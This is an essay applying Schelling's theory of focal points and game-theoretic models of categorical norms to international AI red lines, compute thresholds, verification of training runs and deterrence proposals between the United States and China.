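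Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French centre and was a lead organiser of the call, replied that the wording has to come from a dedicated negotiation. He wrote that putting a specific line in the text would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project", and that even the core team had been unsure how to word the lines. He thought some of the versions they considered would have done more harm than good. He also granted that red lines on AI systems' behaviour have a grey area, but he would not call them generic.

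When habryka wrote that self-replication had no obvious "schelling threshold", Segerie answered that people should then coordinate to create one. He took as his model the safety limit in the nuclear power and aviation industries, which he gave as a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. He said it would not have bothered him if someone had added or removed a zero, as long as there was a threshold. This is a strong form of the expectations view, since it treats the location of the line as almost irrelevant.

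Regulators can make such numbers work because the companies they regulate, such as airlines, have to comply. Rival governments have no regulator above them, but they can negotiate, and this gives Segerie a way around Schelling's condition. Schelling thought that limits needed a sharp edge above all when the two sides had to find them without talking. Negotiators can agree on a number that nobody would have guessed.

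However, a negotiated numerical limit needs other support. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* want a binding treaty and an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to check whether companies and countries comply. Their lines would then be more like the agreements on possessing nuclear weapons than the threshold against using them, which has held even though the states that have these weapons have no treaty banning their use.

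A treaty alone may not create the expectation either. A commenter on *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, the LessWrong post announcing the campaign, brought up the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no means of verification. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret weapons programme after signing, and some of its scientists later said they had heard that the Americans were probably cheating too. Segerie, who knew this history, replied that it was why the call mentions verification and enforcement.

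Precise wording can also turn a category back into a scale. Segerie quoted a line that the American company OpenAI had set itself as an example of a line that is nearly ready for use. OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards if automated AI research cut the time needed for a new generation of models to one fifth of what it was in 2024, for instance to four weeks, and this pace lasted for several months. That is far more exact than "no self-improvement", but a company that needed five weeks would be in much the same position as one that needed four. Schelling would have expected a rival to ask why the line was not somewhere else.

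There is some evidence that opinions are converging. By July 2026 the organisers had held six workshops in five countries, and they reported that the same six areas of risk came up independently in every one, among them offensive cyber capabilities, autonomous weapons and loss of control. "Independently" is probably too strong, since one campaign had convened all the workshops and had already published a list of examples. People who agree on an area of risk may also still disagree about where to draw the line within it, just as two commanders who both know they should stop somewhere in the valley may draw different lines across it. A better test would be to give the participants Schelling's exercise.

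David Manheim, another LessWrong contributor, has a different complaint. He likes red lines that have force behind them, but he thinks the AI field keeps drawing lines that nobody can enforce and that people will inevitably break. He compares this to reservoir managers who respond to falling water by moving the "do not drink below this line" sign down another five feet. This is a serious problem if expectations give a line its authority, because people form expectations by watching what happened last time. Schelling made the same point about war, where breaking one rule weakens the others by showing that nobody can take their authority for granted. The nuclear threshold gained authority with every year it held, while an AI line that moves whenever a company reaches it would make the next one less believable.

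### Human control over nuclear weapons

Diplomats discussing AI keep returning to the phrase "human control". At the UN Security Council in September 2025, China's representative called it essential that AI remain under human control, and France's said that no autonomous weapon operating without such control should make life-or-death decisions. The organisers of the global call had also chosen to emphasise the danger of "losing meaningful human control" because, Segerie explained, most heads of state would not have signed a text about extinction. People with very different interests seem to settle on human control without much prompting, which is roughly how a focal point works.

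The agreement Biden and Xi reached in Lima on 16 November 2024 applies this idea to nuclear weapons. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records in one sentence that the two presidents "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary echoed the point.

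This all-or-nothing rule comes closer to meeting Schelling's condition than any other AI line that governments have endorsed. People would also tend to choose it in a version of his writing exercise, since "no AI decides to launch" is about the first limit most people would think of.

The word "control" makes the line less clear. An AI system could interpret the warning data, estimate that missiles will land in ten minutes and recommend a response, which a president then approves. A human would formally have made the decision, but how much control he had would be debatable. Even supporters of the agreement read it differently. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describes a ban on delegating launch authority "or critical command-and-control decisions" as a principle on which the United States and China already agree, whereas the sentence from Lima covers only the decision to use the weapons.

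The larger problem is secrecy. Outsiders can't see into nuclear command systems, and the White House readout doesn't define human control or provide a way to check it. Both leaders may well comply, because few presidents would want to let a machine start a nuclear war. But their restraint can't build up a tradition as non-use did. Johnson could cite 19 years of non-use because everyone knew that nobody had used a nuclear weapon in that time. Almost two years after Lima, neither government can be as sure that the other has complied for even one year.

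## The view that computing hardware can supply a physical line

People who want a physical line in AI look to the hardware rather than the software, because hardware can be observed from outside. Training the largest AI models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Washington and Beijing can photograph each other's data centres, even though neither can look inside the other's nuclear command system.

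### What a data centre gives away

Hardware gives the clearest evidence of AI development during training. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. The parameters of the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte and would fit on a portable drive. A government that deleted such a model could hardly prove to a rival that no copies were left. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. He concludes that governments would have to stop developers before they train a dangerous model.

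Computing power is often measured in H100s, an Nvidia chip that draws up to 700 watts. Before cooling, 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts, more than 50,000 American homes use on average. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think sites with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because of their size and power draw. They think intelligence services could probably also find a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. These are estimates, not results from a trial in which one team hid a data centre and another looked for it.

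Satellite images can show a building and its cooling equipment, electricity use puts an upper limit on how many chips can be running, and sales records show who bought them. Tracking is easier because a handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. But smuggled chips leave no formal record, as Barnett points out, and a government may refuse to open military sites to foreign inspectors.

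Outsiders also need to know what the chips are doing. A rival can estimate from outside how much a country could train, but not whether it is training anything, because a data centre running a model for customers may look much like one training a new model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore proposes putting devices inside known data centres, including sensors that record power use and taps on the network between chips. It also proposes interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers.

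### The numbers so far

Governments and treaty drafters have already proposed or adopted several compute thresholds:

| Training compute, in operations | Where the line appears | What follows from crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> | California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | The developer must publish safety information |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | The EU's AI Act | The developer must notify the European Commission and manage the model's risks |
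| 10<sup>24</sup> | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Ban |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | The same draft | Ban, if the run is further training of an existing model |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | The same draft | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run |

Neither law forbids crossing its line. The largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations already, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Companies cross both thresholds in the ordinary course of business and then have to file paperwork with the authorities. This may be sensible regulation, but it doesn't build a tradition of stopping at the line.

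The draft treaty would make the number a real limit. Scher and his co-authors, who also work at MIRI, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that enforces it worldwide. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site. They chose 16 to fit the other limits. Someone with 16 undeclared H100s could do a small run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week, but would need two years to perform the 10<sup>24</sup> operations of a banned run.

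Scher and colleagues propose to ban training above a limit lower than the amount of computation developers were already using. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They use the number of operations as the best available substitute, and they set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous.

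Proponents of this view cite as a precedent the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Rivals can therefore agree on a numerical limit, though they may still dispute whether one of them has exceeded it. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations.

### Whether a round number can be focal

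All five thresholds are powers of ten, and no natural boundary is known to exist at any of them. A defender can still appeal to Schelling's remark that a parallel of latitude might serve as a line. Training compute has no natural boundary like a river, so people look for a round number.

Schelling's puzzles support this up to a point. In one, people would win a sum of money if they all named the same sum. All but three named a power of ten, but they chose different ones, and only twelve people named a million dollars.

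The people who write AI thresholds have diverged in the same way. The EU chose 10<sup>25</sup>, California 10<sup>26</sup> and MIRI 10<sup>24</sup>. A preference for round numbers rules out a line at 3.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but it gives no reason to prefer one power of ten to the next, which is ten times larger. No single power of ten stands out, just as no single crossroads stands out on Schelling's map with many crossroads.

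Precedent could single out one of the numbers. California's figure, 10<sup>26</sup>, was already familiar in the United States because President Biden had used it in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked. If enough governments copied one threshold, others might come to expect it, whatever the original reason for choosing it. The threshold would then be a focal point of the kind the expectations view predicts. So far, the precedents use different numbers.

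A parallel of latitude also has a fixed position that both armies can find on a map, but developers can count training compute in more than one way. Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, so the MIRI draft gives two ways to count operations and uses whichever total is higher. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises another difficulty. Developers may use a large model to write training material for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one.

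Negotiators can settle such questions in an annex, so a number that depends on the answers may work well in a treaty. But two rivals are unlikely to arrive at the same number without talking.

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

One proposal tries to use the visibility of hardware without a treaty or a numerical threshold. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

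Hendrycks and his co-authors start with a state whose rival is close to superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of it, the rival may dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Either way, the state has a reason to sabotage the project first. Since every government can foresee this, none should make an open bid for an AI monopoly. They think this is already the default situation and that it needs no lengthy negotiations as long as all sides recognise it, which would make it a tacit bargain in Schelling's terms.

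The sabotage could start with spies who tamper with training data or hackers who quietly degrade a training run. It could escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and then to missile strikes. Large data centres are easy targets. A government could bury one, but construction might take three to five times as long, and hackers and disloyal staff could still sabotage it.

For this to work, rivals have to watch each other's data centres and work out what they are being used for. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to distinguish "destabilizing" projects from sites that only serve consumers. They suggest mutual observation in the spirit of the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. Later, AI systems might inspect code on site and report only whether it complied.

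Data centres give a saboteur a target, but their size doesn't show whether the project inside is destabilising, so the saboteur still has to decide when to attack. The proposal lists defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked problems" that engineering alone can't solve.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI research agenda, describes a similar standoff and predicts that it would be stable only while governments can see a lot of each other's AI projects. They probably can now, because frontier training needs thousands of chips. The projects' security would also have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign spies.

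Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, raises four objections in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). The first is that the evidence rivals would use, such as chips, compute and data centres, may be a poor proxy for progress, since a better algorithm or a way to learn from less data could matter just as much. His example, DeepSeek-R1, is a good one because it surprised officials in Washington even though, by the MIRI estimate, it took less than half the compute set as the EU's threshold.

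Arnold also doubts that observers could keep up. If a laboratory went from a breakthrough to a superintelligence within days, its rivals might not have time to notice and agree on what they had seen. A government that feared this might attack early, on weak evidence. For instance, Washington could see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a final push towards superintelligence.

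His remaining objections concern spying. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some at several sites, so foreign intelligence services have a lot to monitor. This makes it harder to follow new ideas than to count chips, since most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. Spying could also provoke the conflict it was meant to prevent, because an agent who finds out how close a rival is to superintelligence may also find out how to build it.

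The first two objections seem the most damaging to direct comparisons with nuclear deterrence. A government that promises to retaliate for a nuclear attack can wait until the attack has happened, but it would have to sabotage a superintelligence before anyone had built it, and so would have to rely on a forecast.

### The price of a closer look

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a more modest bargain. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. Each would get warning of the other's large runs, and both could keep developing AI without a cap. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks this could appeal to both countries if neither expects a small lead to last.

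He defends watching training compute for now because a large run is "a reasonably visible industrial event". It takes chips, power and coordination, and it can leave evidence before the model is finished. But he does not think compute will remain a good proxy, because reasoning models can gain new abilities by working longer on each question, without any new training run to declare.

Closer monitoring also exposes secrets. To check that a run stayed below a limit, inspectors may want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same data could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. A rival could store the data and learn more from them later with better AI.

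Daley expects these problems to make one another worse. A government that fears spying will restrict access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which mean more spying. He compares this to the 1963 test-ban talks, in which the two sides could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow.

His remedy is to separate the answer an inspector needs from everything else the equipment records, and to let the inspected country check what information has left the building. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. Detecting a breach of a compute threshold therefore depends on politics as well as physics. Satellites may be enough to spot a site that could train far beyond the limit, but inspectors need access to tell a training run just below it from one just above it.

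### What 10<sup>25</sup> stands for after two years

Even a perfectly monitored compute threshold would not mark the same level of capability for long, because developers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less compute. If the compute required falls to a third of its previous level each year, a model that once took 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> after two years. A developer who still used 10<sup>25</sup> operations would get a model that would originally have taken nine times as many.

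| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fall over two years | Operations then needed for what once took 10<sup>25</sup> | Operations once needed for what a 10<sup>25</sup> run then achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 6-fold | 36-fold | 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 3.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 50-fold | 2,500-fold | 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>28</sup> |

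At the sixfold rate, a company could stay just under the EU's threshold and still build a model that, two years earlier, would have required computing power well above California's threshold.

The sixfold figure is the central estimate that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reached by combining the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single measure of capability. They assumed that capability C depends on training compute F as follows:

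C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. Estimates of k averaged 0.168 across families of models that Meta had trained in the same way but at different sizes. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. A rise of that size lets a developer reach the same C with about one-sixth of the compute, because e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup> is about six.

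Their range runs from 1 (no erosion) to 50. At the upper end, the computation needed for a capability that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations today would fall below even MIRI's lowest threshold within two years. Much of the uncertainty comes from k. One family of Meta's models implies a fourfold yearly saving and another a twentyfold one, and Ho and colleagues do not know why the two estimates differ so much. They also had to assume that methods improve at the same rate for small and large runs.

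Other estimates do not narrow the range much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models, which found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

As models take less hardware to train, that hardware also becomes harder to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024. MIRI estimates that intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s but might miss one with 1,000.

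More compute does not always mean a better model either. Epoch AI, a research group, concludes that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the further training that follows the main run. New techniques for reasoning models let developers get the same performance with a main run about ten times smaller.

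This comparison leaves out the compute OpenAI spent on experiments, which probably increased, and Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to need more training compute again. So GPT-5 does not show that compute has stopped mattering. But an inspector who used training compute to judge which of the two models was more capable would probably have put them in the wrong order.

### A line that has to move

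Governments can revise a compute threshold. The European Commission can amend the EU's, and California's technology department has to review the state's definitions every year. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless approved by the coalition's council, where the United States and China would each have a veto.

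Governments cannot lower the limit forever. If better methods cut the computation a capability needs to a third each year, one that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and 16 undeclared H100s could then reach it in a week. If they cut it to a sixth each year, this would take about two and a half years. Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably become unworkable if someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer chip.

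Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into more efficient training. They would check compliance partly by interviewing the people able to do such research, who they estimate number in the thousands or tens of thousands. The hardware line would then depend on a second line around research, which satellites cannot monitor.

A line that moves can remain binding law, but it is less likely to remain a focal point. Manheim's complaint about the reservoir sign was that people relax a limit once they reach it. A compute threshold would instead have to get stricter, which at least does not suggest weakness. Yet President Johnson could count nineteen years of restraint because the rule had stayed the same throughout. After each revision of a compute threshold, each side would have to ask again whether the other accepted the new number. Under the MIRI draft, if they failed to agree,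 the old number would return, and it would permit more capable models every year.

Two governments could instead agree on a formula, such as dividing the threshold by three every January. A simple schedule might be as easy to recognise as a fixed number. But they would have to choose the rate, and estimates range from 1 to 50, so each government could find an expert to support the rate it preferred.

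Hardware may offer a clearer line, between declared and undeclared sites. If all large data centres had to be declared, a secret one with 100,000 chips would break the rule wherever negotiators had set the size limit, and nobody would need to estimate algorithmic progress to recognise the violation. The line is less clear for small sites, where inspectors may never find the chips. As training methods improve, developers could train a dangerous model at one of these sites.

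## Why a kind of act makes a firmer line than a point on a scale

A ban on secret data centres forbids a kind of act, while a ban on training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> operations forbids an amount. Schelling thought that enemies could settle only on limits of kind, but he argued from puzzles and wartime examples. Almost sixty years later, *Why norms are categorical* (Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues, 2018) offered a proof of something similar. Under certain assumptions, a rule that attaches a sanction to a point on a scale cannot be sustained, even if everyone agrees on the point and can measure it almost perfectly.

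They call such a rule a "threshold norm", but "magnitude norm" avoids confusion with the nuclear threshold, which is a category. A categorical norm attaches a sanction to a kind of act, such as using a chemical weapon.

### Two governments and a cut-off

Hoffman and colleagues begin with Syria. Governments have a norm against using chemical weapons, however few people the weapons kill, but no norm against killing more than a certain share of one's own civilians. This is puzzling if the aim is to prevent suffering. The norm against gas can even rule out the less cruel option. President Franklin Roosevelt's military advisers argued that gas would be more effective or humane than conventional weapons on Iwo Jima.

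Suppose the United States and France both follow a rule that they will sanction any government that kills more than 1% of its civilians. Each makes its own estimate of the deaths, with some error, and decides without consulting the other. Neither wants to impose sanctions alone. Washington's payoffs, in arbitrary units, might look like this, and those of Paris would be the same:

| | Paris sanctions | Paris does nothing |
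|---|---|---|
| Washington sanctions | a = 4 | b = 0 |
| Washington does nothing | c = 2 | d = 4 |

If Washington thinks there is a chance x that Paris will act, it can expect 4x from imposing sanctions and 2x + 4(1 − x) from doing nothing. The two are equal when x is two-thirds. In general, a government prefers to act when the chance that the other will act is above

p = (d − b) / (a − c + d − b)

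which is 4/6 here, or about 0.67. A government loses d − b by acting alone and a − c by sitting out while the other acts, so p is high when acting alone is the costlier mistake.

In the table, each government's payoff depends only on which of the two impose sanctions, not on the number of deaths. Much of the result depends on this assumption.

### Why the cut-off moves

Now suppose Washington's estimate is exactly 1%. The French estimate is as likely to be higher as lower, because both sets of analysts' errors scatter evenly around the truth. Washington therefore thinks Paris is 50% likely to act. Its expected payoff is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 from sanctions and 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 from doing nothing, so it does nothing.

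If Washington's estimate is slightly above 1%, it is slightly more than 50% sure that Paris will act, which is still not enough. So in a band above the cut-off, the rule requires Washington to act even though acting is against its interests. Paris has the same band, and each government can work out that the other has one. Neither will act until its estimate reaches the top of the band, so that becomes the real cut-off, and the same reasoning then applies to the new cut-off.

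*The Emergence of Categorical Norms*, a later preprint by largely the same group (Yoeli, Dalkiran and colleagues), gives a formula for how sure one witness can be that the other's estimate is also above a cut-off. For example, suppose the cut-off is 10,000 deaths and estimates can be wrong by up to 1,000 either way. A government becomes 67% sure only when its own estimate reaches 10,367. But if both wait for 10,367, a government with that estimate is only 50% sure that the other's is high enough, so both wait for 10,734, then 11,101, and so on until neither would act at any number. If estimates can be wrong by only ten deaths, the number still rises without end, but by just under four deaths at each step.

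The cut-off moves the other way when p is below one half. A government then loses little by acting alone, so one whose estimate falls just below the cut-off would rather join in punishing, and the cut-off drops until both governments punish everything. The cut-off stays where it was only if p is exactly one half, and nobody could count on the payoffs to produce exactly that value.

Hoffman and colleagues tried several ways to make the rule work. Adding more governments does not help. If ten governments have to decide, one whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off should think it equally likely that any number of the other nine, from none to all, will act. Agreeing to ask only whether the toll was above or below the line does not help either, because each government still knows how close its own estimate was.

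They also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread and a few players tried other cut-offs at random. When p was above one half, the average cut-off rose until nobody punished anything. *Doing what others do does not stabilize continuous norms* (2023) reaches a related conclusion with a separate model of how norms evolve when behaviour can vary by small degrees.

### What a yes-or-no question changes

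Hoffman and colleagues model the norm against chemical weapons by replacing the death toll with a yes-or-no question. Each government sends inspectors to look for chemical residue. In their example, a violation has taken place in 20% of cases, and each government is wrong 5% of the time, either missing a violation or seeing one that never happened.

Out of 1,000 cases, 200 are violations. Washington detects 190 of them and raises 40 false alarms in the other 800, so it finds a violation 230 times. Paris also finds one in 95% of the 190 real cases and 5% of the 40 false alarms, which comes to 79% of the 230. This is above the 67% threshold, so Washington acts. If Washington's inspectors find nothing, the chance that the French found something is about 6%, so Washington does nothing. Neither finding leaves Washington near 50%, so there is no band in which the unravelling could start.

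Hoffman and colleagues work out only the 5% case. The other two rows below are in neither paper, but they follow from the formula that Yoeli and colleagues give for the same model:

| Error rate | Violations detected, per 1,000 cases | False alarms | Chance that the other government saw it too | Do sanctions hold when p is 0.67? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 | 40 | 0.79 | Yes |
| 10% | 180 | 80 | 0.65 | No |
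| 20% | 160 | 160 | 0.50 | No |

With these payoffs, the rule fails once the error rate passes about 9%. At an error rate of 20%, a government that has seen a violation is no surer what the other government will do than one whose estimate is exactly at a cut-off, so a category that is hard to see works no better than a scale.

When violations are rare, detection has to be much more accurate, because false alarms outnumber real sightings. If only 1% of cases are violations, a government with a 5% error rate that thinks it has seen one can be only 19% sure that the other government thinks so too. By the same formula, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.5% for sanctions to hold. Raising the payoff for sanctioning alone also helps. If that payoff is 2 instead of 0, p drops to 0.5, and the rule holds even with a 10% error rate.

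Critics asked why President Obama was considering war with Assad over chemical weapons after doing little to stop Assad from killing roughly 100,000 civilians. Hoffman and colleagues use the model to defend Obama's Syria policy. They argue that governments can sustain a norm against chemical weapons more easily than one against mass killing, and that the chemical weapons norm still prevents some deaths.

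This is a reasonable defence of the policy, though they offer no evidence that Obama thought this way. The category also did not guarantee joint action. In 2013 Britain's Parliament voted against taking part in strikes, and Obama held off when Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons.

### When a number can hold

A magnitude norm can survive when the model's assumptions don't hold. If both governments see the exact death toll, neither has to guess what the other saw. A government can also commit itself in advance, for example through a law that imposes sanctions automatically once its own estimate passes 1%. The law then keeps it from backing out when the estimate is close to 1%.

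A numerical threshold also works when one party can act alone. The US Environmental Protection Agency can sue companies whose emissions push pollution above a set level without needing another agency to sue too. Hoffman and colleagues expect people to use scales freely in such decisions, such as when someone sets a minimum height for the people they date.

The case is harder when a government needs support but also cares about the size of the violation. Suppose the payoff from sanctions rises by h, which is larger for more serious violations, whether or not the other government joins in. At the cut-off, sanctions are now worth 2 + h and doing nothing is still worth 3, so a cut-off can hold where h equals 1. Governments that start with a higher cut-off will drift down to this one, and those that start lower will drift up. Hoffman and colleagues describe all surviving cut-offs as unstable,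 but this one is stable with these payoffs. A line on a scale is therefore possible, but the governments' payoffs determine where it falls. If a treaty sets the line anywhere else, those incentives will move behaviour away from it.

The difference between a category and a scale is a matter of degree, and it depends on how many steps of the scale fit inside the margin of error. Hoffman and colleagues consider a violation that can take only ten values, with estimates that are wrong by at most one. A witness just above the cut-off is then 67% sure that the other witness's estimate is above it, and a witness just below is 33% sure, so the rule holds for any p between 33% and 67%. With 100 values and errors of up to ten, the range shrinks to between 48% and 52%. A scale with a few widely spaced steps can work almost as well as a category if observers seldom mistake one step for another.

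### What one public ruling would change

Hoffman and colleagues suggest that France and the United States could enforce a limit on civilian deaths if they committed to meeting at the United Nations to review all the estimates together. They compare this to a large digital thermometer overlooking Harvard Square. Students could follow a norm of wearing flip-flops only when it reads at least 95 degrees Fahrenheit, because they all see the same display and know that the others see it too.

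Such a reading is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Private briefings can't create common knowledge, because if an expert told Washington and Paris the same number separately, each would know it but neither could be sure that the other did.

Suppose instead that a UN panel publicly rules on whether a government has killed more than 1% of its civilians. If Washington expects Paris to follow the ruling, this turns a point on a scale into a category. Washington can be almost certain that Paris will act after a "yes" and won't act after a "no". Washington's own estimate of the death toll no longer matters, and the panel's may even be wrong, because in the payoff table Washington only needs to know what Paris will do.

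The ruling makes joint action possible but does not compel it. If each government expects the other to ignore the panel, both will ignore it. *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games* (2019) summarises earlier research on games of this general type, in which precise private information leaves only one stable outcome, while public signals can make several possible again. The outcome then depends on what the players expect of one another, so governments would be more likely to follow a panel whose rulings had been followed before than a new one.

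Less formal contact may not be enough. *Global Games with Noisy Information Sharing* (2015) shows that when players share information imperfectly, a simple cut-off based on each player's own belief about the facts is still not stable. But it also quotes an earlier experiment that found "only small differences in behavior" between sessions with common and private information. Real people may therefore coordinate on private estimates better than the theory implies, perhaps because they don't follow every step of the reasoning.

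### One execution or ten

Yoeli and colleagues also tested whether people judge violations by kind. They asked 501 online workers in the United States and Canada about five invented cases. In one, a government executed between one and ten leaders of peaceful protests, while a control group read that rumours of executions had proved unfounded. Participants then said, among other things, whether allied countries should publicly denounce the government's actions. The first execution had an estimated effect of 1.48 on this answer, and each further execution had an estimated effect of 0.01.

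Scale mattered more in another case, where a country had to decide whether to defend a worthless island with between 1,000 and 10,000 inhabitants. Support for defending it rose slightly but reliably with the population, and the total rise from 1,000 to 10,000 was about a third as large as the effect of the attack itself.

Each participant saw only one version of each case. Someone who read about seven executions had no version with two to compare it with, so the answers may have varied so little with the number only because people are bad at judging a number on its own. The result would be more convincing if the same people had compared one execution with ten and still recommended the same response.

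In a second experiment with 578 participants, another player had chosen either a fair die or one biased against a partner, who could lose 25 or 50 cents. Some participants could pay to punish this player, while others took the partner's place and could pay to leave the game. Yoeli and colleagues expected the size of the possible loss to matter more to those who could leave, since in ordinary life people can leave on their own but usually need support from others to punish someone. It did, though not by a wide statistical margin. Both groups paid more when the die was biased.

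Neither experiment checked whether a cut-off would unravel when two witnesses had imperfect information about it, so the model's central claim remains untested. The findings would also fit the simpler explanation that people find categories easier to notice, describe and remember. Hoffman and colleagues accept that this plays some part, but doubt that it can explain why norms stay categorical when the stakes are high and people have time to deliberate, as they did over Iwo Jima and Syria.

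### Rules that leave no room for excuses

*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason for strict rules. In its example, two roommates, Alice and Bob, each clean when they think it is their turn. When Alice says she is overwhelmed with work, Bob can't tell whether this is true. If they agree that Alice cleans on Sundays and Bob on Thursdays, Alice breaks the agreement if she misses a Sunday, whatever her excuse. The schedule is wasteful when she has a good excuse, but it prevents her from using a false one to avoid cleaning.

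In Lie-Panis and colleagues' model, people differ in how much they value the future, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose, as in one of their illustrations, that cooperating means giving up 0.5 and keeping other people's trust is worth 2. Under a rule without exceptions, everyone who scores at least 0.5/2 = 0.25 cooperates in normal times. If the rule allows excuses and a false one succeeds 40% of the time, the minimum rises to 0.5/(0.6 × 2), or about 0.42. People who score between 0.25 and 0.42 cooperate only if the rule is rigid. They expect flexible rules among friends and rigid ones where trust is low, as it is between most nuclear rivals.

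A government that fired one small warhead at a purely military target would have plenty of excuses, and a developer could say that a huge training run was for medical research. A rule without exceptions makes these excuses irrelevant. Such a rule can set a point on a scale instead of banning a kind of act, as the speed limit does, which Lie-Panis and colleagues mention as a rigid rule. Speed limits don't unravel because a police officer can read the speed off an instrument and issue a fine without waiting for a second officer to agree. A rule without exceptions can therefore use a number, as long as someone can measure it well and enforce the limit alone.

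### Detonations, training runs and dangerous skills

Nuclear use fits the categorical case well. A government that detects a nuclear explosion in war does not have to decide whether it was big enough to count, and it can be almost certain that other governments have detected it too. This near-certainty is necessary because nuclear use is so rare that even a low rate of false alarms would leave each government doubting that the others had detected an explosion too.

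A rule that allowed bombs of up to one kiloton would bring the doubt back. If Washington estimated an explosion at 1.1 kilotons, Paris might well put it at 0.9. Hoffman and colleagues mention that Henry Kissinger, later the US secretary of state, once advocated limited nuclear war but gave up the idea because he feared that such a war would escalate out of control.

But the model explains only part of nuclear restraint. A nuclear-armed victim can retaliate without waiting for anyone else, so it can match its response to the size of the attack. The model better fits outsiders, such as allies and trading partners, who would have to decide whether to punish a nuclear attack on someone else and would not want to do so alone.

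A compute threshold is a magnitude norm. Suppose two governments have a tacit understanding to punish anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, that they have the payoffs in the table, and that each can estimate the size of a run to within a factor of two. The first step of the unravelling then moves the effective limit to about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. After ten steps it is about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which is above California's threshold. The model does not predict how long the steps would take, or whether real officials would reason through more than one or two of them.

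The EU's threshold avoids this problem because the European Commission can act against a developer without waiting for another regulator. A number that is a firm line within one jurisdiction can be a weak one between rivals. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require Washington and Beijing to enforce a number together, so they would need inspectors whose findings both accepted in public, or developer-declared figures that both trusted.

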